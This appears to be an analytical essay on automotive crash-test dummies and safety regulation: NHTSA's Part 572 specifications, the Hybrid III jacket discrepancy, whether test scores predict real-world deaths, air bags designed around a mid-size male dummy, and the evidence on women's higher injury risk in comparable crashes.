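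Passive restraints did not become compulsory until many years after 1975. Most of the later dates below come from the D.C. Circuit and the Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984).

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 1971 | NHTSA requires passive restraints in all new cars by August 1975 |
| December 1972 | The Sixth Circuit postpones the requirement until after a new dummy specification |
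| August 1973 | NHTSA publishes Part 572 |
| Late 1974 | Congress bans interlocks and gives itself a veto over restraint rules that belts cannot satisfy |
| 1976 | Transportation secretary William Coleman finds passive restraints feasible but proposes a trial with up to 500,000 cars |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, requires them, phased in over the 1982 to 1984 model years |
| October 1981 | NHTSA cancels the requirement |
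| June 1983 | The Supreme Court finds the cancellation arbitrary |
| July 1984 | The department orders a phase-in from September 1986 to September 1989, unless states covering two-thirds of the population pass belt laws |

The last deadline came fourteen years after the first. Very little of that time was directly due to the need for a better dummy, which NHTSA met within eight months.

The ruling may have had a larger indirect effect. After it postponed the other options, new cars came with interlocks. Drivers hated them, and Congress banned them. Coleman's fear that the public would also reject passive restraints came largely from this episode. Adams disagreed because air bags require no action by the driver. But carmakers had asked NHTSA for the interlock as an alternative to passive restraints, so many would probably have chosen it even without the ruling.

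The years of delay also left little evidence from real crashes. By 1979 only about 12,000 cars with air bags were in use in the United States, far fewer than General Motors had planned to build in one model year. Opponents pointed out that more people had died in frontal crashes in these cars than laboratory tests had predicted. The D.C. Circuit gave this little weight because the sample was small and several of the accidents were unusual. A larger fleet would have made it easier to tell whether the predictions were wrong.

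Any delay put lives at risk. The Department of Transportation counted about 22,000 deaths a year in the front seats of cars between 1981 and 1983, about 55 percent of them in frontal impacts. Air bags could not have saved all of these people, and many could have saved themselves by wearing a belt. Even so, if the ruling contributed a year or two to the delay, the resulting loss of life would be a serious harm to accept for a more consistent dummy.

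Before the ruling, NHTSA had shown little urgency about making the dummy more consistent. In 1971 it acknowledged that it could legally "freeze" the dummy's design with detailed drawings, but said that this did not seem desirable yet. It froze the design within a year of losing in court. The dummy did become more consistent, but the problem did not disappear. Repeatability and the adequacy of the Part 572 dummy were still among the subjects of the public comments that the department summarized for its 1984 rule.

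### What Part 572 fixes

The 1966 Act generally leaves car design to manufacturers, and NHTSA's standards set only the performance a car must achieve. Part 572, by contrast, defines a dummy mainly through instructions for building one. NHTSA had explained in 1971 that it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to describe a dummy's performance so precisely that every copy behaved alike. Freedom over design may help a carmaker find a better way to protect people, but dummies built to different designs give inconsistent results.

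The eCFR's *§ 572.31 General description* includes a parts list and drawings for the mid-size male Hybrid III, a list of sensors taken from a NATO document, and a manual for taking the dummy apart, inspecting it, putting it back together and adjusting its limbs. One drawing sets the weight, centre of gravity and resistance to rotation of each main part.

Part 572 also contains the qualification tests. For the knee test, technicians keep the leg at 66 to 78 °F (19 to 26 °C) for at least four hours, then strike the knee with a pendulum at 6.9 feet a second (2.1 m/s). The peak force must be between 1,060 and 1,300 pounds (about 4,700 to 5,800 newtons), which allows a variation of about 10 percent on either side of the midpoint. The manufacturer builds the knee to the drawings, and the test can reveal a bad batch of material or an aged part.

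These rules restrict NHTSA more than they restrict carmakers. NHTSA explained in *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (1996) that it must use the Part 572 dummy in its compliance tests, while a manufacturer that takes due care may certify a car with a different dummy or a different test. The manufacturer then risks the car failing when NHTSA tests it with the Part 572 dummy.

The same 1996 rule changed Hybrid III's hips and ankles after petitions from Ford, Toyota, Honda and Nissan. In severe tests, metal in the thigh could strike metal in the pelvis and cause false spikes in the readings. NHTSA added urethane bumpers to prevent this. It also let the ankles bend further. The new parts cost about $3,410 per dummy.

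NHTSA had predicted that the changes would not affect FMVSS 208 test results, but further testing showed small effects. Chest readings fell by up to 10 percent for passengers and rose by up to 5 percent for drivers, and the head injury criterion rose by more than 10 percent in some tests. NHTSA accepted this because the head readings rose only when they were well below the limit. That was probably a sensible decision, but it slightly changed the test for some cars, even though the legal limits stayed the same.

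NHTSA had to correct its new qualification test for the hip. It had proposed applying a torque of up to 250 foot-pounds, but carmakers and a test laboratory objected that this was too much. The agency agreed that such a load could compress the hip's bumper until it began to fall apart, and lowered the maximum to 150 foot-pounds.

### The jacket that never matched its drawings

The small female Hybrid III entered Part 572 in 2000. A sleeveless, foam-filled vinyl jacket covers its ribs and represents flesh, including breasts. The specification had two sheets of drawings for the jacket, which showed different overall shapes and breast positions. When NHTSA (2025) corrected the drawings, it acknowledged that no manufacturer had produced a jacket that met the specification.

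Two companies, First Technology Safety Systems (FTSS) and Denton, made dummies with different jackets. In 2003 FTSS asked NHTSA to change the specification to match its product. NHTSA refused, saying the differences had no significant effect if the seat belt was in the right position. Studies by Transport Canada and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers later found that the two companies' dummies performed differently in the kinds of tests that FMVSS 208 requires.

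In 2006 the Alliance asked NHTSA to test each car with the brand of dummy that its manufacturer had used, and the agency agreed. Like the promise that the Sixth Circuit had rejected in 1972, the arrangement was meant to protect carmakers from differences between dummies. It was more objective than that promise because NHTSA chose the jacket before the test and did not have to judge afterwards why two results differed. But NHTSA could now test similar cars with different instruments, and a borderline car might pass only because its manufacturer owned the right brand.

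The arrangement could not last, because jackets shrink and wear out. FTSS and Denton merged in 2010 to form Humanetics, which stopped making both old jacket designs in 2015. By then SAE had published a common design that fitted either company's dummy, and the Alliance had petitioned NHTSA in February 2014 to adopt it. According to NHTSA, the petitioners included Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen and BMW.

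NHTSA proposed the change in December 2019 and issued the final rule in January 2025, almost eleven years after the petition. The agency used some of that time to improve the specification. It added measurements of the jacket's outer shape so that a new supplier could not introduce new differences. After measuring more jackets, it relaxed several tolerances it had set too tightly. It also made some dimensions non-binding because technicians had no consistent points to measure them from. Without these corrections, Part 572 might again have excluded jackets that worked well.

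The 2025 rule also fixed the dummy's steel spine. Screws inside it worked loose during crashes and rattled, which added noise to the chest accelerometers' signals. The industry and NHTSA had known about the problem since the mid-2000s, and SAE had published a solution in 2011. In the meantime, laboratories had to take the dummy apart and tighten the screws before each test.

The 25 years of tests still had value, because dummies with the new jacket performed almost the same as dummies with the old ones. But throughout that time, the drawings that should have guaranteed objectivity described a jacket that nobody made, and the qualification tests did not reveal the discrepancy.

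### Moving to newer dummies

Hybrid III was a better instrument than Hybrid II but took 21 years to replace it in the regulations. General Motors introduced Hybrid III in 1976 and later petitioned NHTSA to accept it. NHTSA did so in July 1986, but only as an alternative to the older dummy. Carmakers could use either until September 1997, when Hybrid III became the only one allowed.

Letting companies choose between the old and new dummies for a period makes the change easier, because they do not have to redesign a car midway through its production. But a carmaker may also choose whichever dummy makes its car look safer, and the choice can last much longer than intended. NHTSA (1998) described the Hybrid III dummy representing a six-year-old child as the only advanced dummy of that size. In 2011 NHTSA still let makers of child seats choose the older Hybrid II child dummy "until further notice",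 while it worked to make the newer dummy easier to use.

WorldSID has advanced slowly in the United States. When NHTSA upgraded the side-impact standard in 2007, it chose other dummies. In its report on the 2022 transport budget, a House of Representatives committee was still looking forward to the "eventual adoption" of WorldSID.

The same committee was more impatient about THOR. It noted that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years and wrote that it was "anxiously awaiting" the mid-size male version. In September 2023, NHTSA proposed adding this dummy to Part 572. In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA said it was still considering the comments and had not decided on its next steps. Euro NCAP, which is not bound by the American Act, already uses THOR in its ratings.

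Carmakers have often objected to new dummies or to particular readings from them. Ford, for example, asked NHTSA to disregard the neck readings from its dummies of one-year-old and three-year-old children, but the agency refused in *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; Denial of Petitions for Reconsideration*. Carmakers have also complained that THOR's chest sensors are unreliable and that the shoulder belt slips towards its neck. They have an interest in delay, since a new dummy may expose weaknesses in cars that now pass. But they have also asked for improvements. General Motors offered changes to J963 before the *Chrysler* ruling and later petitioned for Hybrid III, and the industry asked for the jacket correction long before NHTSA made it.

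The jacket is the best argument for finding a dummy's faults before it enters Part 572, because a mistake in the drawings can take decades to remove, but it is a weaker argument for waiting until a dummy has no faults. Hybrid III needed new hips and ankles ten years after NHTSA adopted it. During that revision, Ford and Chrysler complained that the dummy's lower spine did not transmit loads as a person's would. NHTSA replied that a dummy made of different materials from a human body can never be completely biofidelic.

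Waiting also means relying for longer on Hybrid III, which has only one sensor for chest compression. A reasonable compromise would be for NHTSA to allow THOR as an option, as it did with Hybrid III, but set a date at the start for retiring Hybrid III. Adding THOR to Part 572 would only define the instrument. NHTSA would also have to amend FMVSS 208 to set limits on THOR's readings before a car could fail because of them.

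## What happens when cars are designed to pass a dummy test?

Carmakers know in advance which dummy, speed and limits the tests will use, and they design their cars accordingly. This has made cars safer on the whole, but it also led to air bags that protected mid-size men and killed some children and short drivers.

### Lives saved by the standards

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* reports that the agency has evaluated safety technologies since 1975, typically by comparing models built just before and just after a technology was introduced.

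Dummy tests account for only part of this total. It includes better brakes and electronic stability control, which prevent crashes and are tested without dummies. Seat belts account for about half the lives saved in 2019, and they work only if people wear them. Carmakers would also have fitted some of the equipment without a law. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, attribute 63 percent of the net benefits to legal requirements and the rest to voluntary fitting. That division depends on assumptions about what carmakers would have done without the requirements.

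### Do better scores mean fewer deaths?

To find out whether test scores predict survival, researchers have to compare cars that scored well with cars that scored badly. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) showed that ordinary death rates are a poor basis for this comparison. In the late 1980s the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60, mostly because different people drove them. Adjusting for car size and the driver's age and sex did not solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's adjusted death rate was about a third higher.

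Kahane therefore studied head-on collisions, where it hardly matters who was driving badly beforehand because both cars are in the same crash. He found 396 fatal collisions between cars from the 1979 to 1991 model years in which both drivers wore belts and NCAP had tested both models or close equivalents. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to calculate how many deaths to expect. For collisions between 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars and 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars, his formulas predicted 10.8 times as many deaths among the women.

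In 125 of the collisions, one model's driver dummy had recorded more than 56 g at the chest in its NCAP test and the other's had recorded 56 g or less. Eighty drivers died in the cars with the higher readings, against 68.2 expected. In the cars with the lower readings, 74 died, against 77.6 expected. The reduction in risk for the better cars was

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 0.19, or 19 percent.

Similar comparisons gave a 14 percent reduction for the head injury criterion, 20 percent for thigh force and 26 percent for a score combining all three. Some of these figures are probably a little too high, because Kahane chose the 56 g boundary for giving the largest reduction in a sample of about that size, and he fitted the weights in the combined score to the same collisions. But many other boundaries also gave significant results, and his overall estimate was 15 to 25 percent.

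It is odd that thigh force predicted deaths, because leg injuries are seldom fatal. Kahane's explanation was that well-designed cars tend to do well on every reading, so thigh force may have predicted deaths without having much to do with their cause. If so, a carmaker that improved only the knee padding would get a better score, but that score would no longer indicate a safer car.

A second analysis, GAO's *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995), found that NCAP scores identified bad cars better than they ranked good ones. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, divided cars into fifths by score. The worst fifth had significantly higher death rates in frontal crashes, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another. Kahane likewise found no significant difference between exceptionally good cars and average ones.

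Random variation may be part of the reason, since NCAP usually tested only one car of each model. When GAO compared NCAP's results with those from the manufacturers' own versions of the test, the star ratings matched in only about half of cases and differed by two stars or more in 8 percent. A buyer choosing between a four-star and a five-star car might have been relying on a difference that a second test would reverse.

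The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its first crash test, in 1995, was a frontal impact at 64 km/h across 40 percent of the car's width. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared those ratings with deaths. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund) did the same for the side test, in which a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV strikes the car at 50 km/h. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) studied a newer frontal test with 25 percent overlap.

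| Study | Real crashes | Reduction in driver deaths, good rating against poor |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Head-on, between similar vehicles | 74% (range of uncertainty 28% to 91%) |
| Farmer | All two-vehicle crashes | 34%, not statistically significant |
| Teoh and Lund | Impacts on the driver's side | 70% |
| Teoh and Monfort | All frontal crashes | 12% |

The reductions tend to be larger when the real crashes resemble the test. The 12 percent reduction is small partly because most frontal crashes are not small-overlap crashes. Confounding does not seem to explain the side-impact result. Before adjustment, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 73 percent less likely to die in a crash of this kind, and adjusting for age, sex, vehicle type and weight lowered that only to 70 percent. Every vehicle in the study had side air bags, so the difference was not due to some vehicles lacking them.

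Teoh and Lund also analysed the parts of the rating separately and found that how far the barrier had pushed in the pillar between the doors predicted deaths better than any of the dummy's readings. When they analysed all the parts together, the structural rating was still strongly related to survival, but the chest rating no longer had a significant relationship with it. These results are a good reason to measure damage to the cabin as well, since a collapsing cabin is dangerous to people of any size. They do not prove that the dummy's readings were useless, because there were only 357 deaths and the ratings overlapped.

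*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that IIHS ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. This figure is much less secure than the studies behind it. It assumes that the share of cars rated good would never have risen without IIHS, although federal standards and NCAP were also pushing carmakers to improve. It also uses deaths per registered vehicle with little adjustment for who was driving, which is the kind of comparison Kahane warned against. Schumacher and colleagues note that their results are close to those of the adjusted studies. That supports their view that good-rated cars are safer, but not that IIHS deserves the credit for all of them.

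### Air bags designed for an unbelted man

In the early 1990s, the compliance test for FMVSS 208 used only passive restraints. An unbelted dummy representing a mid-size man sat in a car that hit a barrier at 48 km/h, so the air bag had to provide most of the force to stop the dummy, and it had to inflate very quickly. If the car slowed at 17 g, as the Saturn Vue did on average, an unbelted driver 28 centimetres from the wheel would reach it in about 0.06 seconds. Carmakers used powerful inflators to fill a large bag in time.

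An air bag like this is dangerous to anyone very close to it when it inflates. Short drivers sit nearer the wheel, and braking before a crash can throw an unbelted child against the dashboard. Summers, Hollowell and Prasad report in *Analysis of Occupant Protection Provided to 50th Percentile Male Dummies Sitting Mid-Track* that NHTSA had counted 63 drivers killed by air bags in minor or moderate crashes by 1 December 2000. Forty-nine were women, 40 of them no taller than 163 centimetres. Early evaluations found that air bags reduced the overall risk of death for adults by 11 to 14 percent but raised it by about 21 percent for children under ten.

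The official test could not reveal the danger air bags posed to drivers sitting close to them because its dummy sat too far back. NHTSA and Transport Canada ran 48 km/h barrier tests with a small female dummy and the seat fully forward. The dummy's neck readings exceeded the limits in 59 percent of older models and 45 percent of 1998 models, which had less forceful air bags. The mid-size male dummy's readings stayed within the limits in comparable tests.

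Summers and colleagues then crashed matching pairs of 1999 models, one with each dummy. In the belted tests, head readings were low for both dummies, but the small female dummy's combined neck load was two to three times the male dummy's. In three of the five pairs, her chest acceleration in the driver's seat was 52 to 56 g, while his was 38 to 48 g. In those cars, her chest was only 15 to 20 centimetres from the steering wheel. In two of them, she struck the wheel's lower rim, which also got in the way of the air bag.

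The small woman differed from the man in both size and seating position, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two. In one test, an unbelted small female driver had a combined neck reading of 1.29, above the limit of 1.0. When the researchers repeated the crash with her seat 76 millimetres further back, the reading fell to 0.74. A single repeat is weak evidence, but it suggests that distance from the air bag was a large part of the problem.

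Size probably mattered more in the third car. Its shoulder belt seemed to give way at about 5,000 newtons, which limited the force on the man's chest. The belt force on the woman peaked at 4,170 newtons, so the belt may never have given way for her. Summers and colleagues suggest that the designers optimized the belt for the male dummy and left it too stiff for a smaller person.

The male dummy's measurements in these tests were a reasonable guide to what would happen to a man of its size in the same seating position. But NHTSA had tested too few sizes and positions, and replacing Hybrid III with a more humanlike dummy of the same size would not have solved that.

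### Weaker air bags and new tests

In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily amended FMVSS 208 so that carmakers could redesign air bags quickly. The amendment let them test unbelted protection on a sled, which puts the car through a standard deceleration without crushing it, instead of running the car into a barrier. The sled test was generally easier for an air bag to pass, so carmakers could use weaker ones. Many reduced the peak pressure, slowed the pressure rise or made the bag smaller. In later models they also recessed the air bag, changed how it was folded and added straps inside to restrain it.

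A weaker air bag may fail to stop a heavy, unbelted man in a severe crash. In its 2000 rule, NHTSA brought back the barrier test for unbelted dummies because it represented real crashes better, but set the speed at 32 to 40 km/h, down from 48 km/h. Consumer groups wanted to keep 48 km/h for passenger cars. NHTSA explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2001) that the lower speed let carmakers improve protection and reduce the danger from air bags at the same time. It admitted that it could not rule out worse protection in faster crashes if carmakers weakened their air bags substantially.

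The rule also required tests, with the car stationary, for injuries caused by the air bag itself. A carmaker can show that the passenger air bag switches off when a young child is in the seat. Technicians check this with child dummies sitting, kneeling, standing and lying on the seat, and in child seats installed properly and improperly. Alternatively, the carmaker can show that the air bag inflates gently enough when an unbelted child dummy is against the dashboard. On the driver's side, technicians put the small female dummy against the steering wheel in two positions and set off the air bag.

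In another test, a car carrying belted small female dummies hits a deformable barrier with part of its front at up to 40 km/h. This impact slows the car more gradually, so a poor sensor may set off the air bag late, when even a belted driver has moved close to it.

The new tests still differed between the dummies. When NHTSA raised the speed of the belted barrier test to 56 km/h, it initially did so only for the mid-size male dummy. The agency said it had little information on whether carmakers could meet the limits for the small female dummy at that speed, and had begun tests to find out.

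Deaths caused by air bags became much rarer in later cars, but it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the new dummies and tests. Carmakers had started fitting weaker air bags about six years before the new rule began to take effect in September 2003, and parents were also moving children to the back seat.

### The untested side of the car

IIHS found a similar gap in its own frontal test. It investigated how people were still being killed or seriously injured in cars rated good in its 40 percent overlap test, and in 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test. This test involves only 25 percent of the car's width, so the impact can miss much of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal crash.

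The new test struck only the driver's side. Carmakers strengthened that side, but protection on the passenger's side lagged. Extra steel adds cost and weight, and on the passenger's side it would not have improved the rating. IIHS added a passenger-side test in 2017 to make sure both sides improved.

Little evidence yet shows how much adding the passenger-side test has helped. Schumacher and colleagues found that a good rating in the driver-side test was associated with a 20 percent lower death rate for belted occupants, while a good rating in the passenger-side test was associated with a death rate only 3 percent lower. Many cars carry no front passenger, so a real benefit on that side would be harder to detect. No published study has examined the passenger-side test separately.

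As with the air bags, the dummy was not the problem, because an identical one in the passenger seat could have revealed the weakness if IIHS had struck that side of the car.

### When every car passes

A test becomes less informative as more cars pass it. GAO could not use the federal compliance tests to study deaths, partly because there were few tests and partly because most results were clustered well below the limits. In the IIHS side test, 17 percent of vehicles earned a good rating in 2003, and every vehicle tested in 2010 did. IIHS later introduced a revised version of the test.

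High pass rates can mean that carmakers have largely solved a problem or that the test no longer detects it. In 2022, IIHS stopped two tests, including one of roof strength, because nearly all vehicles were earning good ratings. By then, updated federal standards required roofs nearly as strong as a good rating did, and earlier research had linked stronger roofs with fewer serious injuries, so the roof test had probably served its purpose.

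The other test measured how well seats and head restraints protected against whiplash in a 20 mph (32 km/h) rear impact. According to Jalopnik's *These 3 Compact SUVs Failed The IIHS's New Whiplash Prevention Test*, people in cars with good ratings were still suffering whiplash. IIHS developed a replacement that adds a 30 mph (48 km/h) impact and examines how the head moves relative to the spine. Only four of the first 18 small SUVs tested earned a good rating. One of the worst had a head restraint that pushed the dummy's chin down towards its chest.

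The old whiplash test may have used too few speeds, and it may also have measured the wrong things. Marcy Edwards, who developed the new test, said that researchers "don't fully understand the mechanisms that cause whiplash injuries". If the new measurements do not correspond to the cause of the injury, adding speeds will not make them better predictors. IIHS will need injury records from people in the newly rated cars to check whether the new measurements predict injury.

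### Designing to the test and cheating

A carmaker that strengthens only the tested side of a car is following the rules. The car will protect a driver in a real crash just as it did in the laboratory. Cheating means making a car behave differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen did this with exhaust emissions, using software that recognized the official test and cut pollution while the test was running.

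The same trick could in principle work with air bags that use seat sensors, because some sensors already respond differently to dummies and people. But this difference can be an unintended technical problem. NHTSA reported that Toyota had asked the agency to work with the industry on better dummies because many sensor systems had trouble recognizing the existing ones.

Poorly written procedures can also make a test easier without anyone cheating. TRW, an air bag supplier, warned NHTSA that when technicians moved a child dummy towards the dashboard, it might touch the windscreen first and stop far from the air bag. The air bag could then pass without being tested at close range. Nothing in NHTSA's account suggests that any company had exploited this flaw.

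Regulators can discourage narrow designs by testing across a range of conditions. DaimlerChrysler and Toyota asked NHTSA to run the unbelted barrier test only at 40 km/h, instead of at any speed from 32 to 40. They argued that protecting unbelted dummies at the lower speeds might keep them from meeting the separate requirement for gentle inflation. The conflict was real, because an air bag strong enough to stop an adult may injure a child near it, but NHTSA kept the range. With a single test speed, a carmaker could have set the air bag to inflate forcefully at 40 km/h and too weakly at 35.

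## Are women hurt more often in similar crashes, and are the dummies to blame?

In similar crashes, women are more likely than men to suffer moderate injuries, especially to the arms and legs. They are also more likely to die, but in recent cars the difference is small. The male dummy probably contributed to these differences, because carmakers designed air bags and belts around it for decades. Other causes contributed too, and no study has yet measured how much of the difference is due to the dummy.

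### Why the published figures differ

The most quoted figures for women's extra risk are 17, 47 and 73 percent, and they measure different things. Kahane's 2013 report for NHTSA estimated a 17 percent higher risk of death. Bose and colleagues (2011) put the extra risk of serious injury among belted drivers at 47 percent. The 73 percent comes from Forman and colleagues' 2019 study of belted front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. NHTSA's latest injury study, *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), gives Forman's result as 1.7 times the odds of a serious injury and 2.4 times the odds of a moderate one.

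Comparing odds exaggerates the difference in risk when an injury is common. If 10 in 100 men are injured, their odds of injury are 10 to 90. If women's odds are 2.4 times as high, they are 24 to 90, which means about 21 in 100 women are injured. The women's risk is therefore about 2.1 times the men's.

In the table below, "moderate" means AIS 2 or higher and "serious" means AIS 3 or higher. The fourth study is by Brumbelow and Jermakian of IIHS. The fifth, *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022), updated Kahane's work.

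| Study | People and crashes | How it made crashes comparable | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose, 2011 | Belted drivers | Regression with fewer variables than Craig | Serious injury: odds 47% higher |
| Kahane, 2013 | Front seats, fatal crashes, 1960–2011 models | Two people in the same car | Death: risk 17% higher |
| Forman, 2019 | Belted, front seats, frontal crashes | Regression with fewer variables than Craig | Moderate: 2.4 times the odds; serious: 1.7 times |
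| Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021 | Frontal crashes in which an air bag inflated | Only crashes between well-matched vehicles, or with one vehicle | Moderate: 2.2 times the odds; serious: no significant difference |
| Noh and colleagues, 2022 | Front seats, fatal crashes | Two people in the same car | Death: risk 18.3% higher in 1960–2009 models, 6.3% in 2010–2020 models |
| Craig and colleagues, 2026 | All seats, age 13 and over, excluding crashes that were mainly rollovers | Regression with 23 variables | Moderate: odds 39% higher; serious: no significant difference |

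Kahane's 17 percent is a historical average. In his data 78 percent of the vehicles had no air bags, so the figure should not be used to describe a new car. Forman's figures apply only to belted people in frontal crashes. Noh's 6.3 percent is the better figure for deaths in modern cars, but it does not cover nonfatal injuries.

### Two people in the same car

Men and women drive different cars in different ways, so Kahane and Noh used double-pair comparison. They took vehicles with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. Suppose that when a woman drives with a man beside her, 120 drivers die for every 100 passengers, and when both are men, 105 drivers die for every 100 passengers. A female driver's risk of death is then 120/105 of a male driver's, or about 14 percent higher. The speed, the vehicle and the driver's recklessness affect both people in the car, so they largely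 cancel out.

Noh and colleagues combined this method with regression to allow for age, using 255,566 vehicles in crashes from 1975 to 2019. The difference was 6.3 percent for 2010–2020 models, give or take 5.4 percentage points, and 2.9 percent for 2015–2020 models, give or take 9.8 points. The range for the 2015–2020 models includes no difference at all, but also a difference as large as the one in cars built ten years earlier.

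Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, give higher figures. They found that 25-year-old women in passenger cars were 20 percent more likely to die than men the same age in crashes from 1975 to 2020, and 12 percent more likely in crashes from 2010 onwards. These figures do not contradict Noh's, because the difference between the sexes is largest among young adults and many of the cars that crashed after 2010 were built well before then.

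### Moderate and serious injuries

Craig and colleagues used two national samples of police-reported crashes, covering 2000 to 2015 and 2017 to 2022. They studied 25 kinds of injury in six types of crash, with a separate model for each of the 150 combinations. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. If the sexes were equally at risk, chance would produce seven or eight significant results, split between women and men. The models overlap, so they are not 150 independent tests, but a split of 39 to none is too lopsided to be chance.

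The difference shrank as the injuries became more severe. Excluding crashes that were mainly rollovers, women had 39 percent higher odds of a moderate injury and 15 percent higher odds of a serious one. The estimate for serious injuries was not statistically significant, but its range, from 3 percent lower to 35 percent higher, is too wide to show that the risks are equal. Women's estimated odds of death were 11 percent lower, which was also not statistically significant.

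Women's odds of a moderate foot or ankle injury were 2.2 times men's. Serious injuries to the legs and arms were also significantly more common among women, while serious injuries to the head, neck, chest and abdomen were not. Rollovers were an exception to the general pattern, with women's odds of serious injury 61 percent higher than men's. But the rollover models used the number of times the roof faced the ground instead of the vehicle's change in speed.

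These estimates depend heavily on how the researchers handled missing data. About 68 percent of the occupants lacked at least one value the models needed, most often the change in speed, height or weight. Craig and colleagues filled each gap with a value from another occupant, did this ten times, and combined the results. When they used only complete records, women's odds of a moderate injury were 85 percent higher than men's, instead of 39 percent, and their odds of a foot or ankle injury were 4.2 times men's. Borrowed values can make a real difference look smaller, but a false difference can appear when two-thirds of the sample is discarded. Part of the disagreement with Forman may therefore come from how missing data were handled rather than from safer cars.

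The models also adjust for height and body mass index (BMI), which helps show whether sex matters apart from size. But if a woman is at greater risk than her husband because she is shorter, the difference counts as an effect of height, not sex. The models also adjust for whether people were trapped or thrown out, which depends partly on how well the car protected them.

The 2023 version of this study is unreliable because its analysis of each body part left out everyone with no injury there. It compared people with moderate head injuries, for example, only with people who had minor ones. That version found the results for body parts about evenly split between the sexes, but after NHTSA corrected the mistake, most of the estimates were higher for women.

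### Volvo's claim of equal protection

In October 2026 the British magazine Auto Express published *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* (Jervis, 2026), with a summary saying that women do not get the same protection "unless they are in a Volvo". The claim comes from a study that Lotta Jakobsson and Thomas Broberg of Volvo's own safety centre presented at the ESV vehicle safety conference that year.

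According to Dnews' *Volvo*, a Greek press report, the study covered more than 50,000 crashes since 1970, involving over 80,000 people. It looked at belted occupants aged 13 and over and counted injuries such as fractures and loss of consciousness, but not bruises. The risk of injury was 79 percent lower in 2010–2019 Volvos than in those of the 1970s for all drivers, and 88 percent lower for women. Business Motoring's *Crash protection for women improving faster than overall average, Volvo finds* adds that the risk in the newer cars was equal for men and women.

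If all these figures are right, women driving Volvos in the 1970s had about 1.75 times the average driver's risk (0.21/0.12), and that difference has disappeared. The result is worth taking seriously because the database is large and covers an unusually long period, but this is Volvo's study of its own cars. Injuries in recent models are rare, so a claim of equality needs a margin of error to show how large a difference the data could have missed. Because the study includes no other makes, it cannot show that Volvo protects women better than its competitors.

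### Vehicles and types of crash

One explanation for women's greater injury risk, unrelated to dummies, is that men and women tend to drive different vehicles and have different kinds of crashes. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* reports that more than 20 percent of the men in its data crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5 percent of the women. Men also tended to crash in the heavier vehicles within each class. When one vehicle hit the side or back of another, men were more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is at lower risk.

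Before allowing for any of this, Brumbelow and Jermakian found that women in frontal crashes had 3.1 times men's odds of a moderate injury and 1.9 times their odds of a serious one. They then limited the comparison to "compatible" crashes, which Automotive Fleet's *Vehicle Injury Risks are Higher for Women* describes as single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a difference in size or weight between the vehicles was small or would not have mattered much. In these crashes, women had 2.2 times men's odds of a moderate injury and nearly the same odds of a serious one (0.98 times men's).

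Vehicle choice and crash type could therefore explain most of the difference in serious injuries, but they explain only part of the difference in moderate ones. Even in compatible crashes, women were more than two and a half times as likely as men to suffer a moderate leg injury.

Studies of people in the same car also suggest that differences in vehicles and crashes do not fully explain the gap. Mediafax's *Femeile au cu 60% mai multe riscuri de a fi rănite*, a Romanian press report, describes research at Graz University of Technology on about 2,000 Austrian crashes from 2012 to 2024, which found that women were 60 percent more likely to be injured than men in the same crashes and vehicles. Corina Klug, who led the project, said that women sit in the passenger seat more often, and that this adds to the difference but does not account for it. The 60 percent figure covers injury in general,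 so it is not directly comparable with the figures for serious injury.

### Seats, bodies and restraints

Short drivers sit closer to the steering wheel, and tests by Summers and colleagues suggested that this increases the load on the neck. But sitting close to the wheel cannot fully explain women's deaths, because front passengers have no wheel or pedals in front of them, and Noh and colleagues found a larger difference between women and men for front passengers (21.5 percent) than for drivers (14.3 percent) across all model years. For passengers, the problem may be seat position. The Graz researchers found that the front passenger seat was especially dangerous when it was far back or reclined, because belts and air bags are designed for people sitting in normal positions.

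Women's bones are on average less dense, which would help explain why they suffer more fractures at a given load. Women also lose bone faster than men after menopause, so the difference between the sexes should grow with age. But in Noh's data, the difference in deaths was usually largest between the ages of 16 and 24, and in the oldest group women drivers were less likely to die than men. The Graz study, however, found women over 50 particularly at risk of injury. Both findings could be right, since injuries such as a broken ankle or wrist are rarely fatal.

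Klug gave more emphasis to body shape and weight distribution. A belt that lies properly across a man's chest and pelvis may load a woman's differently, and a scaled-down male dummy might not show this.

The best evidence that the male dummy is to blame comes from restraints that carmakers tuned to it. Air bags of the 1990s killed a number of short women, and the shoulder belt in Summers and colleagues' tests seemed too stiff for the small female dummy.

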